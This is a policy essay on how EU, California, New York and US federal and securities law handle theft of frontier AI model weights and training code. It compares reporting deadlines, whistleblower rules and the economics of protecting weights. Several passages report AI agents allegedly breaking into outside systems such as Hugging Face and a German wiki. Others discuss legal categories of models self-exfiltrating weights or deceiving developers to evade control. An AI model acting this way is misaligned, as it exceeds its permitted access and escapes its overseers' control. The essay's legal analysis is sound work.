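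However, the Code's glossary defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to, or transfer of, a model's weights "or associated assets". The Code does not define these assets. Configuration files stored with a model would probably count, but it is less clear whether a repository of training code that the developer uses for many models would.

Under the Code, signatories' reports to the AI Office should cover developments that materially change systemic risk, such as a new architecture that uses computing power much more efficiently or a technique that makes it easier to train a model across distant sites. The drafters evidently understood that methods can affect public safety. Yet the Code contains no specific measures to stop someone stealing these methods from the developer, and reporting them means that the AI Office also holds a description of them. The Act requires the Office to keep that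 information confidential.

Like the omission in Anthropic's policy, this one is a weakness because someone who steals the methods behind one dangerous model could use them to build another.

### The reporting clock

Under Measure 9.3, signatories promise to send the AI Office an initial report on a serious incident. The deadline depends on what their model led to.

| Result | Initial report due within |
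|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code sets a shorter reporting deadline for a security breach than for a death, perhaps because an intruder may still be inside the network. The period begins when the signatory learns, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved.

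Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that someone copied its newest model the previous August. The developer must send an initial report by 6 March. While the incident remains unresolved, it must also send updates at least every four weeks, with the first due by 3 April. If it fixes the security weakness on 20 April, its final report is due within 60 days, by 19 June.

Under the glossary's definition, a developer can resolve a theft without recovering the stolen copy. The developer must repair the harm only "if possible", but must also assess and reduce the remaining risks. The Commission issued a form for serious-incident reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

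### Whether theft by an outsider counts

In the example, the developer's duty under Measure 9.3 depends on whether the involvement of the signatory's model "directly or indirectly" led to the breach. When an intruder logs in with a stolen key and copies the weights, the model is stolen but hasn't led to the breach.

Several parts of the text favour this narrow reading:

- The final report must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, and the inputs that produced them. In an ordinary theft there may be none.
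- Recital 115 of the Act likewise refers to serious incidents that the "development or use of the model causes".
- The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft is not on that list, and the Code states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own.

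A lawyer might call a stolen model serious harm to property. That would be a stretch, because the developer still has its model.

The case for a broader reading rests mainly on the glossary, which defines exfiltration as an act by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". If theft by outsiders never counted, the drafters would have had little reason to add the second group or to put "self" in brackets. The Code should also, by its own terms, be interpreted according to its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a regulator with that purpose would want to know about the theft of a frontier model. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists "exfiltration of model weights" under the five-day deadline.

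The drafters probably meant to include thefts by outsiders, and a cautious signatory would report one. But the wording doesn't plainly require it, and the case for a duty to report is weaker still for a company that has not signed, because it is bound only by the Act's own definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), argues that reporting laws should cover model theft even when no harm has followed. The paper is mainly about US states, but the same amendment would settle the question in the EU.

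OpenAI's reports in 2026 show how much discretion companies have over which incidents to report. It told the AI Office when its models broke into Hugging Face. But it filed no report after independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there.

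Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when.

In all three cases OpenAI's own models were the alleged intruders, so their involvement was much easier to establish than it would be in a theft of weights. Even so, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

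### The 72-hour rule for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a clearer rule for breaches of personal data. An organisation that discovers one must notify its national regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

| | Personal data under the GDPR | Weights under the Code |
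|---|---|---|
| Who has to report? | Any organisation responsible for the data | Signatories whose models have systemic risk |
| What starts the clock? | Learning of the breach | Learning that the model was involved |
| How long do they have? | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Does the cause matter? | No | The model must have led to the breach |
| Who else has to be told? | The people affected, if the risk is high | National authorities, where applicable |

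If an intruder copies a customer list, the weights of a frontier model and the training code at the same time, the developer has three days to report the theft of the customer list, and its lawyers will know what the report must contain. It has five days to report the theft of the weights, if the broader reading of the Code is right. It probably never has to report the theft of the training code under these two laws, unless the files contain personal data or count as "associated assets".

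The two extra days allowed for reporting stolen weights rarely matter, because nobody can revoke a stolen copy, and investigators may need the time to work out what was taken. The more important difference is that the GDPR treats unauthorised access as a reportable event in itself, without requiring a company to show that the data caused the break-in.

The GDPR's duty to warn the people affected by a data breach has no useful equivalent when model weights are stolen. Governments could still use a warning to look for the thief or strengthen defences against what the model can do.

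### Signatories and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 applies to any company whose model has systemic risk, whether or not it signs. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate adequate security in some other way.

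The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing the model. She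 did not name the companies that received the requests. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests are an early step and do not establish that either company's security is inadequate.

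The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. A team of 36 can read the security plans of 5 to 15 developers, but it would struggle to inspect many data centres.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the duties for models with systemic risk may therefore not cover a model still in internal testing.

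A frontier model may be most valuable to a thief just before its release, so it matters whether the Act's security duties apply by then. Recital 115 and the Code both call for security along the "entire model lifecycle", which the Code takes to include development before launch. This is a good argument that the duties apply before release to a model its developer later sells in the EU, but a much weaker one for a model the developer keeps for its own research.

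## Model theft under California's SB 53 and other United States law

California's main AI safety law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Unlike the EU's Code, which lists protections for weights, SB 53 makes large developers describe their own. Developers must report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

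### What large developers must publish

The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model must publish a "frontier AI framework", a safety policy much like Anthropic's, if its revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

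"Internal parties" would include an employee like Linwei Ding. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could admit that it doesn't try to stop sophisticated insiders and still comply. The developer only has to follow what it writes. If it promises that two people will approve every request for access to weights and then lets staff skip the second approval, it has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. Because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, developers have a reason to keep their promises but also to word them vaguely.

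The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their security "in specific detail". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups compared this to a bank publishing a map of its security cameras, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Their concern was fair, though the draft let developers redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity. The final law still allows these redactions and requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" security.

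A developer that redacts part of a document must explain why, where it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* points out that SB 53 gives officials no power to read the redacted parts. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. California officials may therefore know less about a developer's weaknesses than the EU's AI Office does.

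The publication rule, like Anthropic's policy, covers weights but not training code.

The 10^26 threshold may also exclude some of the models most worth stealing. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the threshold. If they also fall below it under California's way of counting, they aren't frontier models under SB 53, and neither of its rules on weights applies to them. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving such models. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

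### When stolen weights become a "critical safety incident"

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

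The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Read literally, SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule does not cover a theft of weights that has not yet injured anyone. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused an injury. If a developer learned that a thief was using its stolen model to prepare a poison, SB 53 alone would not require it to report this until someone was injured. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law should not depend on companies doing so voluntarily.

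The developer also usually can't tell whether the condition has been met, because it can't see how anyone uses a stolen copy. Someone would have to investigate the injury, find that a model helped cause it, identify the model and tell the developer. The 15 days would start only then, perhaps years after the theft.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because of the injury condition, a summary that reports no weight thefts would be almost no evidence that developers had kept their weights safe.

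Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could therefore stay silent about a reportable theft without risking the $1 million penalty.

### How the injury condition entered the bill

The 8 July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted any exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident. It counted a loss of control only if there was death, injury or property damage, so the drafters evidently considered when to require harm and chose not to for stolen weights. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave "theft of sensitive technical details" as its example of what companies would have to report.

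State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted a heavy rewrite in early September, and the text of 5 September added the words "results in death or bodily injury". The official explanation, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, is that legislators were addressing opponents' concerns by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

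The schedule left little time to object. The committee held another hearing on 11 September because of the changes, and its chair allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate passed it on 13 September.

It is still unclear who asked for the condition. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked with TechNet, a trade group. Wiener could not recall many details, and his office said it could not answer questions about who had edited which lines. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower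 Protections* reports that the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

The trade groups had complained in July about "vague triggers" for reporting. They also argued that a developer could not be expected to report incidents in systems that other companies had built on its model. The second argument is reasonable for an open-weight model that thousands of firms have adapted, but it hardly applies to a theft from the developer's own servers, which the developer is best placed to notice.

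A better argument for some kind of condition is that the July wording covered all "unauthorized access" to weights. A researcher who opened the wrong folder might have triggered a report to the attorney general, and a developer with thousands of staff could have sent the state many trivial notices. Requiring an injury before a report is due removes these notices, but also nearly all the useful ones. Legislators could instead have covered only the copying of weights out of the company, or only models with dangerous capabilities.

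Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights could enable catastrophic outcomes. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks, said that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, supports incident reports because they let governments step in before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes", according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Governments have much less time to step in if a report arrives after the first injury.

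SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, broader definition, under which an exfiltration of weights counts if it results in death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition only determines which employees are protected, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and doesn't widen the duty to report. A security engineer who looks after weights would probably qualify. If the developer hid a theft, the law would protect the engineer for telling the attorney general only if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken SB 53 or was creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A developer that broke its own published security promises would be violating SB 53.

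### One theft under two California laws

Suppose a criminal breaks into a California AI developer on 1 March 2027 and copies the weights of the developer's newest frontier model, its training code, and an unencrypted file with the names and driving licence numbers of 600 Californians. The developer discovers the break-in on 2 March, and nobody is hurt.

California's data breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, covers a name combined with a driving licence number. Since January 2026, it has given companies 30 calendar days after discovering a breach to notify the people affected. They can take longer if the police ask them to, or if they need time to work out what was taken and secure their systems. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them.

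| What the criminal copied | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 600 names and licence numbers | The 600 people | 1 April |
| | The attorney general | 16 April, if the notices go out on 1 April |
| The weights | Nobody | None |
| The training code | Nobody | None |

If the file had contained 400 names, the developer would still have to write to those people but not to the attorney general.

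Suppose the developer learns on 10 September that somebody has used the stolen model to help poison a neighbour, who survived. The theft has resulted in bodily injury if a court accepts that the model's help caused it. The developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 September, more than six months after discovering the theft. If the poisoner is still at large and likely to try again, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

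The data breach law, by contrast, requires a company to notify people once it reasonably believes that a stranger has acquired their data, whether or not anyone has misused it. Legislators accepted long ago that people need the warning before any fraud occurs. Uber, for example, had found no misuse when it sent state authorities its notices about its drivers' data.

The data breach law also covers credentials that consist of a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account. It usually does not cover a company's own cloud key, because the key is not an individual's personal information. If the criminal had used a stolen cloud key to reach the weights, neither law would require the developer to report the theft of the key.

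As with the GDPR, making the developer warn the public about the stolen weights would serve little purpose. But the developer could report the theft to the state in confidence, since SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a developer would probably have to report the theft within five days.

### Whether theft could count as a "catastrophic risk"

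A theft might also be reportable under the second kind of critical safety incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things listed in the law.

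| What the model must do | When a person steals the weights | When an AI system steals them |
|---|---|---|
| Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not at the time of the theft; possibly later, if someone uses the copy for this | The same |
| Carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, with no meaningful human supervision | No, because a person carried out the attack | Yes, if the system is a frontier model |
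| Evade the control of its developer or user | Probably not | Yes, if the model copies itself out or escapes its user's control |

An ordinary theft most arguably fits the third row, because the developer has lost control of a copy and a lawyer could try to call this evasion. But the law refers to a model "evading" control, which doesn't describe a file that someone steals.

The $1 billion alternative applies only if the incident involves one of the three kinds of conduct, so a person who copies a $5 billion model does not cause catastrophic harm as SB 53 defines it. The loss could also be hard to establish. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, such as trade secrets, and a company could value its best model at more than $1 billion. But the law excludes falls in share value, and the developer still has its original after the theft.

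SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably brings theft into a developer's planning. It includes "storage", and careless storage that let terrorists steal a model could materially contribute to an attack. A large developer should therefore consider theft in its framework. The reporting rule is weaker because it doesn't require a developer to report a theft until an attack has followed.

If, outside a test, a model deceived its developer to copy its own weights out, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it within 15 days even if nobody was hurt. The developer would not have to report a criminal's theft of the same weights unless someone was hurt. This is odd, because a criminal might do just as much damage with them.

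### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to making theft reportable with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original text covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and named the "compromise or release of model weights" as a possible cause. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm.

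Theft alone would not always have met that test, because stealing a harmless model would not have increased the risk of serious harm. But stealing a model that could help make a biological weapon almost certainly would have met it. The test was better drafted than California's because it excluded trivial incidents without requiring that someone be harmed first.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's language replaced much of the original text. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the amended law's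 critical safety incidents, which include unauthorised access to weights "resulting in death or injury", so theft alone doesn't count in New York, just as it doesn't in California.

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days. Developers have 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation could remove much of the difference between the two states' deadlines.

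In the March 2027 example, the developer would have nothing to report to New York until the poisoning, because the state's deadline, however short, does not apply to a theft that has hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover model theft even when it causes no harm, and they would have to persuade legislators in both California and New York.

### Federal proposals

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

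Blocking a release does not affect a copy that a thief already has. Tests before launch could still help indirectly if they showed officials how dangerous a model was and officials then pressed the developer to guard it accordingly. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which might restore some of the scrutiny that California dropped. How much the audits help protect weights depends on whether they cover security as well as the models' behaviour.

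The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal discussion draft from June, would have turned leading state rules into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would have required large developers to report safety incidents to both federal and state regulators. If Congress adopts a similar standard and copies California's definition of an incident, federal law will have the same gap created by the injury condition.

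Congress could also close the gap for California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, provided the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. A federal rule that covered theft without injury would qualify on that point. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could require such reports before Congress does.

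### Disclosure to investors

Securities law is the only area of US law discussed here that can require a company to disclose the theft of model weights or training code when nobody has been hurt. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed US company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rules cover any information on systems the company owns or uses, including rented cloud machines, so they apply whether the thief took weights, code, keys or customer records.

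Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose the developer in the example is listed and decides on Friday 5 March 2027 that the theft is material. It must file by Thursday 11 March, three weeks before the deadline for writing to the 600 Californians. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, but need not include technical detail that would hinder the response. The US attorney general can delay the filing if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

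The theft of a model would very likely be material for a company whose main product is that model. A conglomerate with large advertising and cloud businesses could more plausibly decide that the theft wasn't material. The test is about money, as it is under trade secret law, so a company might never report the theft of an old but still dangerous model on Form 8-K. Companies without publicly traded shares don't have to file the form.

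A company preparing to list its shares must also describe the main risks to investors, as Anthropic had to when it filed a registration statement known as an S-1 in 2026. If the company warns that thieves might take its models or its customers' data, investors can learn which losses it fears, but the company is not reporting that a theft has happened.

In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when the company knew of two actual intrusions. It also fined Mimecast, an email security company, $990,000 for playing down a breach by not disclosing what kind of code the intruder had stolen or how many encrypted credentials the intruder had accessed. Investors were entitled to know about both the code and the credentials, which is more detail than California requires a developer to report to the state's emergency services.

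## Is theft of weights and code a distinct systemic risk?

Securities law makes companies disclose thefts that may cost investors money, but the case for treating stolen weights and code separately from other breaches rests mostly on harm to everyone else. That case depends on whether the harm differs in kind from that of losing credentials or personal data, and whether it spreads beyond the company that lost the files. A theft can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Stolen credentials spread harm from firm to firm but are an old problem, while the theft of a small company's image model is a newer kind of loss that mainly hurts its owner.

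Gekker and colleagues consider model theft a systemic risk, since they think state theft of frontier models is more than any one company can handle. A May 2026 Cloud Security Alliance paper, written with help from AI, takes the same view. Banerjee doubts that most stolen weights are worth much, though he worries about unreleased models. The EU's Code of Practice falls in between, because it exempts models weaker than one that anyone can download.

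### Whether the harm differs in kind

People who think weights are different usually start from the fact that nobody can recall a copied model. This distinguishes weights from keys, which can be revoked, but not from personal data, since Uber cannot recall the stolen images of its drivers' licences either.

A better reason to treat model theft as a distinct risk is that a stolen model can be used against people unconnected to the theft. A stolen licence number helps a thief impersonate one driver, while a model that can find software flaws or explain how to grow a pathogen helps whoever holds it harm anyone.

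LLMjackers can also use a powerful model, but only through a service that still has its safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards. People can also remove the safeguards of open-weight models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The loss of safeguards through theft therefore matters mainly for abilities that no open model has.

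Training code differs from personal data for a similar reason, though the danger is less direct because the thief still has to build a model.

Weight theft is not always worse than other breaches. Someone with stolen credentials for a hospital's network could endanger patients the same day, and most models that companies own would be harmless no matter who had them.

Trade secret law deals with this difference only partly. It covers both weights and code, and a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft. The law works tolerably when the owner is the only victim and a court can reach the thief. But prosecution comes after the copying, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that US indictments of people in China are hard to enforce whatever the charge. The offence also doesn't take into account danger to third parties.

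### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The strongest objection to the systemic view is that similar weights may soon be publicly available. If an open-weight model matches the stolen one a few weeks after the theft, the thief and anyone who wants to misuse the copy have gained very little.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

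The 93-day figure overstates how long a thief would have been ahead, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, when the gap was 64 days. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had a better model than any open one for only about two months.

Other open-weight models took longer to catch up, with gaps of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Ergo came out on 1 December, after Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score, so its gap is better evidence about Amazon than about how long a thief's advantage lasts.

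The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an average lag of about three months, so open models do not seem to be steadily closing the general gap.

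Open models are further behind at hacking, which matters more for public safety. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported a similar gap in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

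An undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably more accurate, although eight benchmarks is a small sample.

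A simple sum turns these lags into a thief's lead. If an open-weight model matches a closed one L months after the closed model's release, and the thief copies the closed model d months after its release, then

lead = L − d months.

If the theft happens before the release, d is negative and the lead is longer.

| When the thief copies the model | Lag of 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Lag of 6.5 months (hacking) | Lag of 9 months (private benchmarks) |
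|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 5 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| On release day | 2 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months after release | None | 3.5 months | 6 months |

On these figures, a stolen model rarely stays ahead of free ones for more than a year, so a thief who misuses it mostly makes a danger arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal, because defenders use that time to prepare. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a thief gains nothing by stealing a model that is only as good at hacking. But a stolen model half a year ahead of it would presumably do more, and software makers would not yet have adjusted to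 attackers who had it.

Banerjee's objection also assumes that open-weight developers will eventually release models with every dangerous ability. They may not, because a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, and a government could forbid the release of some models. None of these lags was measured by testing how much models help with biological weapons, and in that area a stolen model might stay ahead of open-weight models for much longer than a general index suggests.

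### What a thief needs to run it

Frontier models need expensive hardware, which should limit how much harm a thief can do. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, an earlier version of its model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If an established developer cannot meet demand for its own model, a gang could not meet that demand with a stolen copy.

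But a group planning a single attack does not need to serve the public. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's H200, can hold 1,128 gigabytes. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, running all eight for a 30-day month costs

8 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $17,280.

Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but even a model ten times as large would cost about $173,000 a month on these assumptions. A criminal syndicate could afford that, though a teenager could not. Hardware costs limit how many people can use a stolen model at once much more than they limit what one determined group can do.

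The cost matters less over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. These are new, smaller models rather than compressed copies of the old ones, so they do not make a stolen file easier to run, but after about a year they leave a person at home with little reason to want it.

### Whether it spreads from firm to firm

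Credential theft is by far the better-documented systemic risk in the supply-chain sense, as the Fireworks breaches showed. Copied weights don't give an attacker access to further systems.

Stealing a model could plausibly harm other companies in one way. A thief can test inputs on a private copy until one reliably defeats the model's defences, then use that input against the original. If thousands of companies rely on the original, all of them are exposed until its developer notices. Nobody has reported such a case, and the thief would usually find it simpler to steal the companies' access keys.

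Concentration in the AI industry is a stronger reason to expect losses to spread. Gekker and colleagues observe that a small number of private laboratories do most AI development. These laboratories rent machines from a few cloud providers, so one flaw in a provider's systems could expose the weights of several developers. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity under US control and 14% under China's. Those shares are for countries rather than companies, so they are only indirect evidence of how few providers an attacker would need to break into.

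Concentration also makes defence easier. If a dozen or so developers hold nearly all the most dangerous models, a government can inspect each developer, which it could not do for the millions of organisations that hold personal data.

Sceptics can also point out that nobody has documented a large harm from stolen weights. The old leaks are evidence against the view that any leak will be disastrous, but those models were so weak that we can infer little from them about a leak of a 2026 frontier model.

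A company that does not own a frontier model should spend on protecting its keys before its weights, because stolen keys have already hurt many similar companies. That spending also helps protect any weights it has.

### Who pays for protection

A developer that loses a dangerous model bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the theft. In an invented example, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and the public an average of $4 billion, which includes a small chance of catastrophe. A security measure costing $30 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. On average, the measure would save the developer $20 million a year, which is less than it costs, but it would also save the public $80 million a year.

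| | Expected saving per year | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| To the developer alone | 2% × $1 billion = $20 million | No |
| To the developer and the public | 2% × $5 billion = $100 million | Yes |

A developer that considered only its own finances would reject the measure, even though society as a whole would gain more than three times what it costs. This conclusion depends on the invented figures. If the developer expected to lose $2 billion, it would buy the protection out of self-interest.

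Developers of frontier models have large commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, perhaps larger than most companies have to protect customer records. The gap between this incentive and the harm that theft could cause is probably widest for older models, which earn little but may still be dangerous. Open-weight models will often match them by then, which limits the damage, but may not if the danger lies in something that open-weight developers leave out.

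Companies also underinvest in protecting personal data, and for the same reason. Lawmakers have partly corrected this by requiring breach notices and by letting regulators or victims seek money. These remedies work because the victims are identifiable. A driver, for example, knows which company's breach exposed their licence. But someone injured with the help of a stolen model may never learn that a model was involved, let alone whose it was, so the developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

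Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". Their experts ranked partnerships between governments and developers sixth for importance. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying to protect the property of some of the world's most valuable companies. A binding security standard would make the companies pay instead, but it would be harder to write and would do little about threats that companies need classified intelligence to address.

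### Theft by a state

A foreign intelligence service can steal a model without intending to sell it or attack anyone with it. The argument for calling such a theft systemic is that it could shift the balance of power between countries.

Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. If a lagging country stole such a model and used it for six months, it would complete

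5 × 6 = 30 months

of research at its old pace, a gain of two years. In practice the gain would be smaller. Research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and on the Federal Reserve's figures the United States had more than five times as much high-end computing capacity as China. The victim would be using the model too, so the theft would stop it from pulling further ahead rather than put the thief in front.

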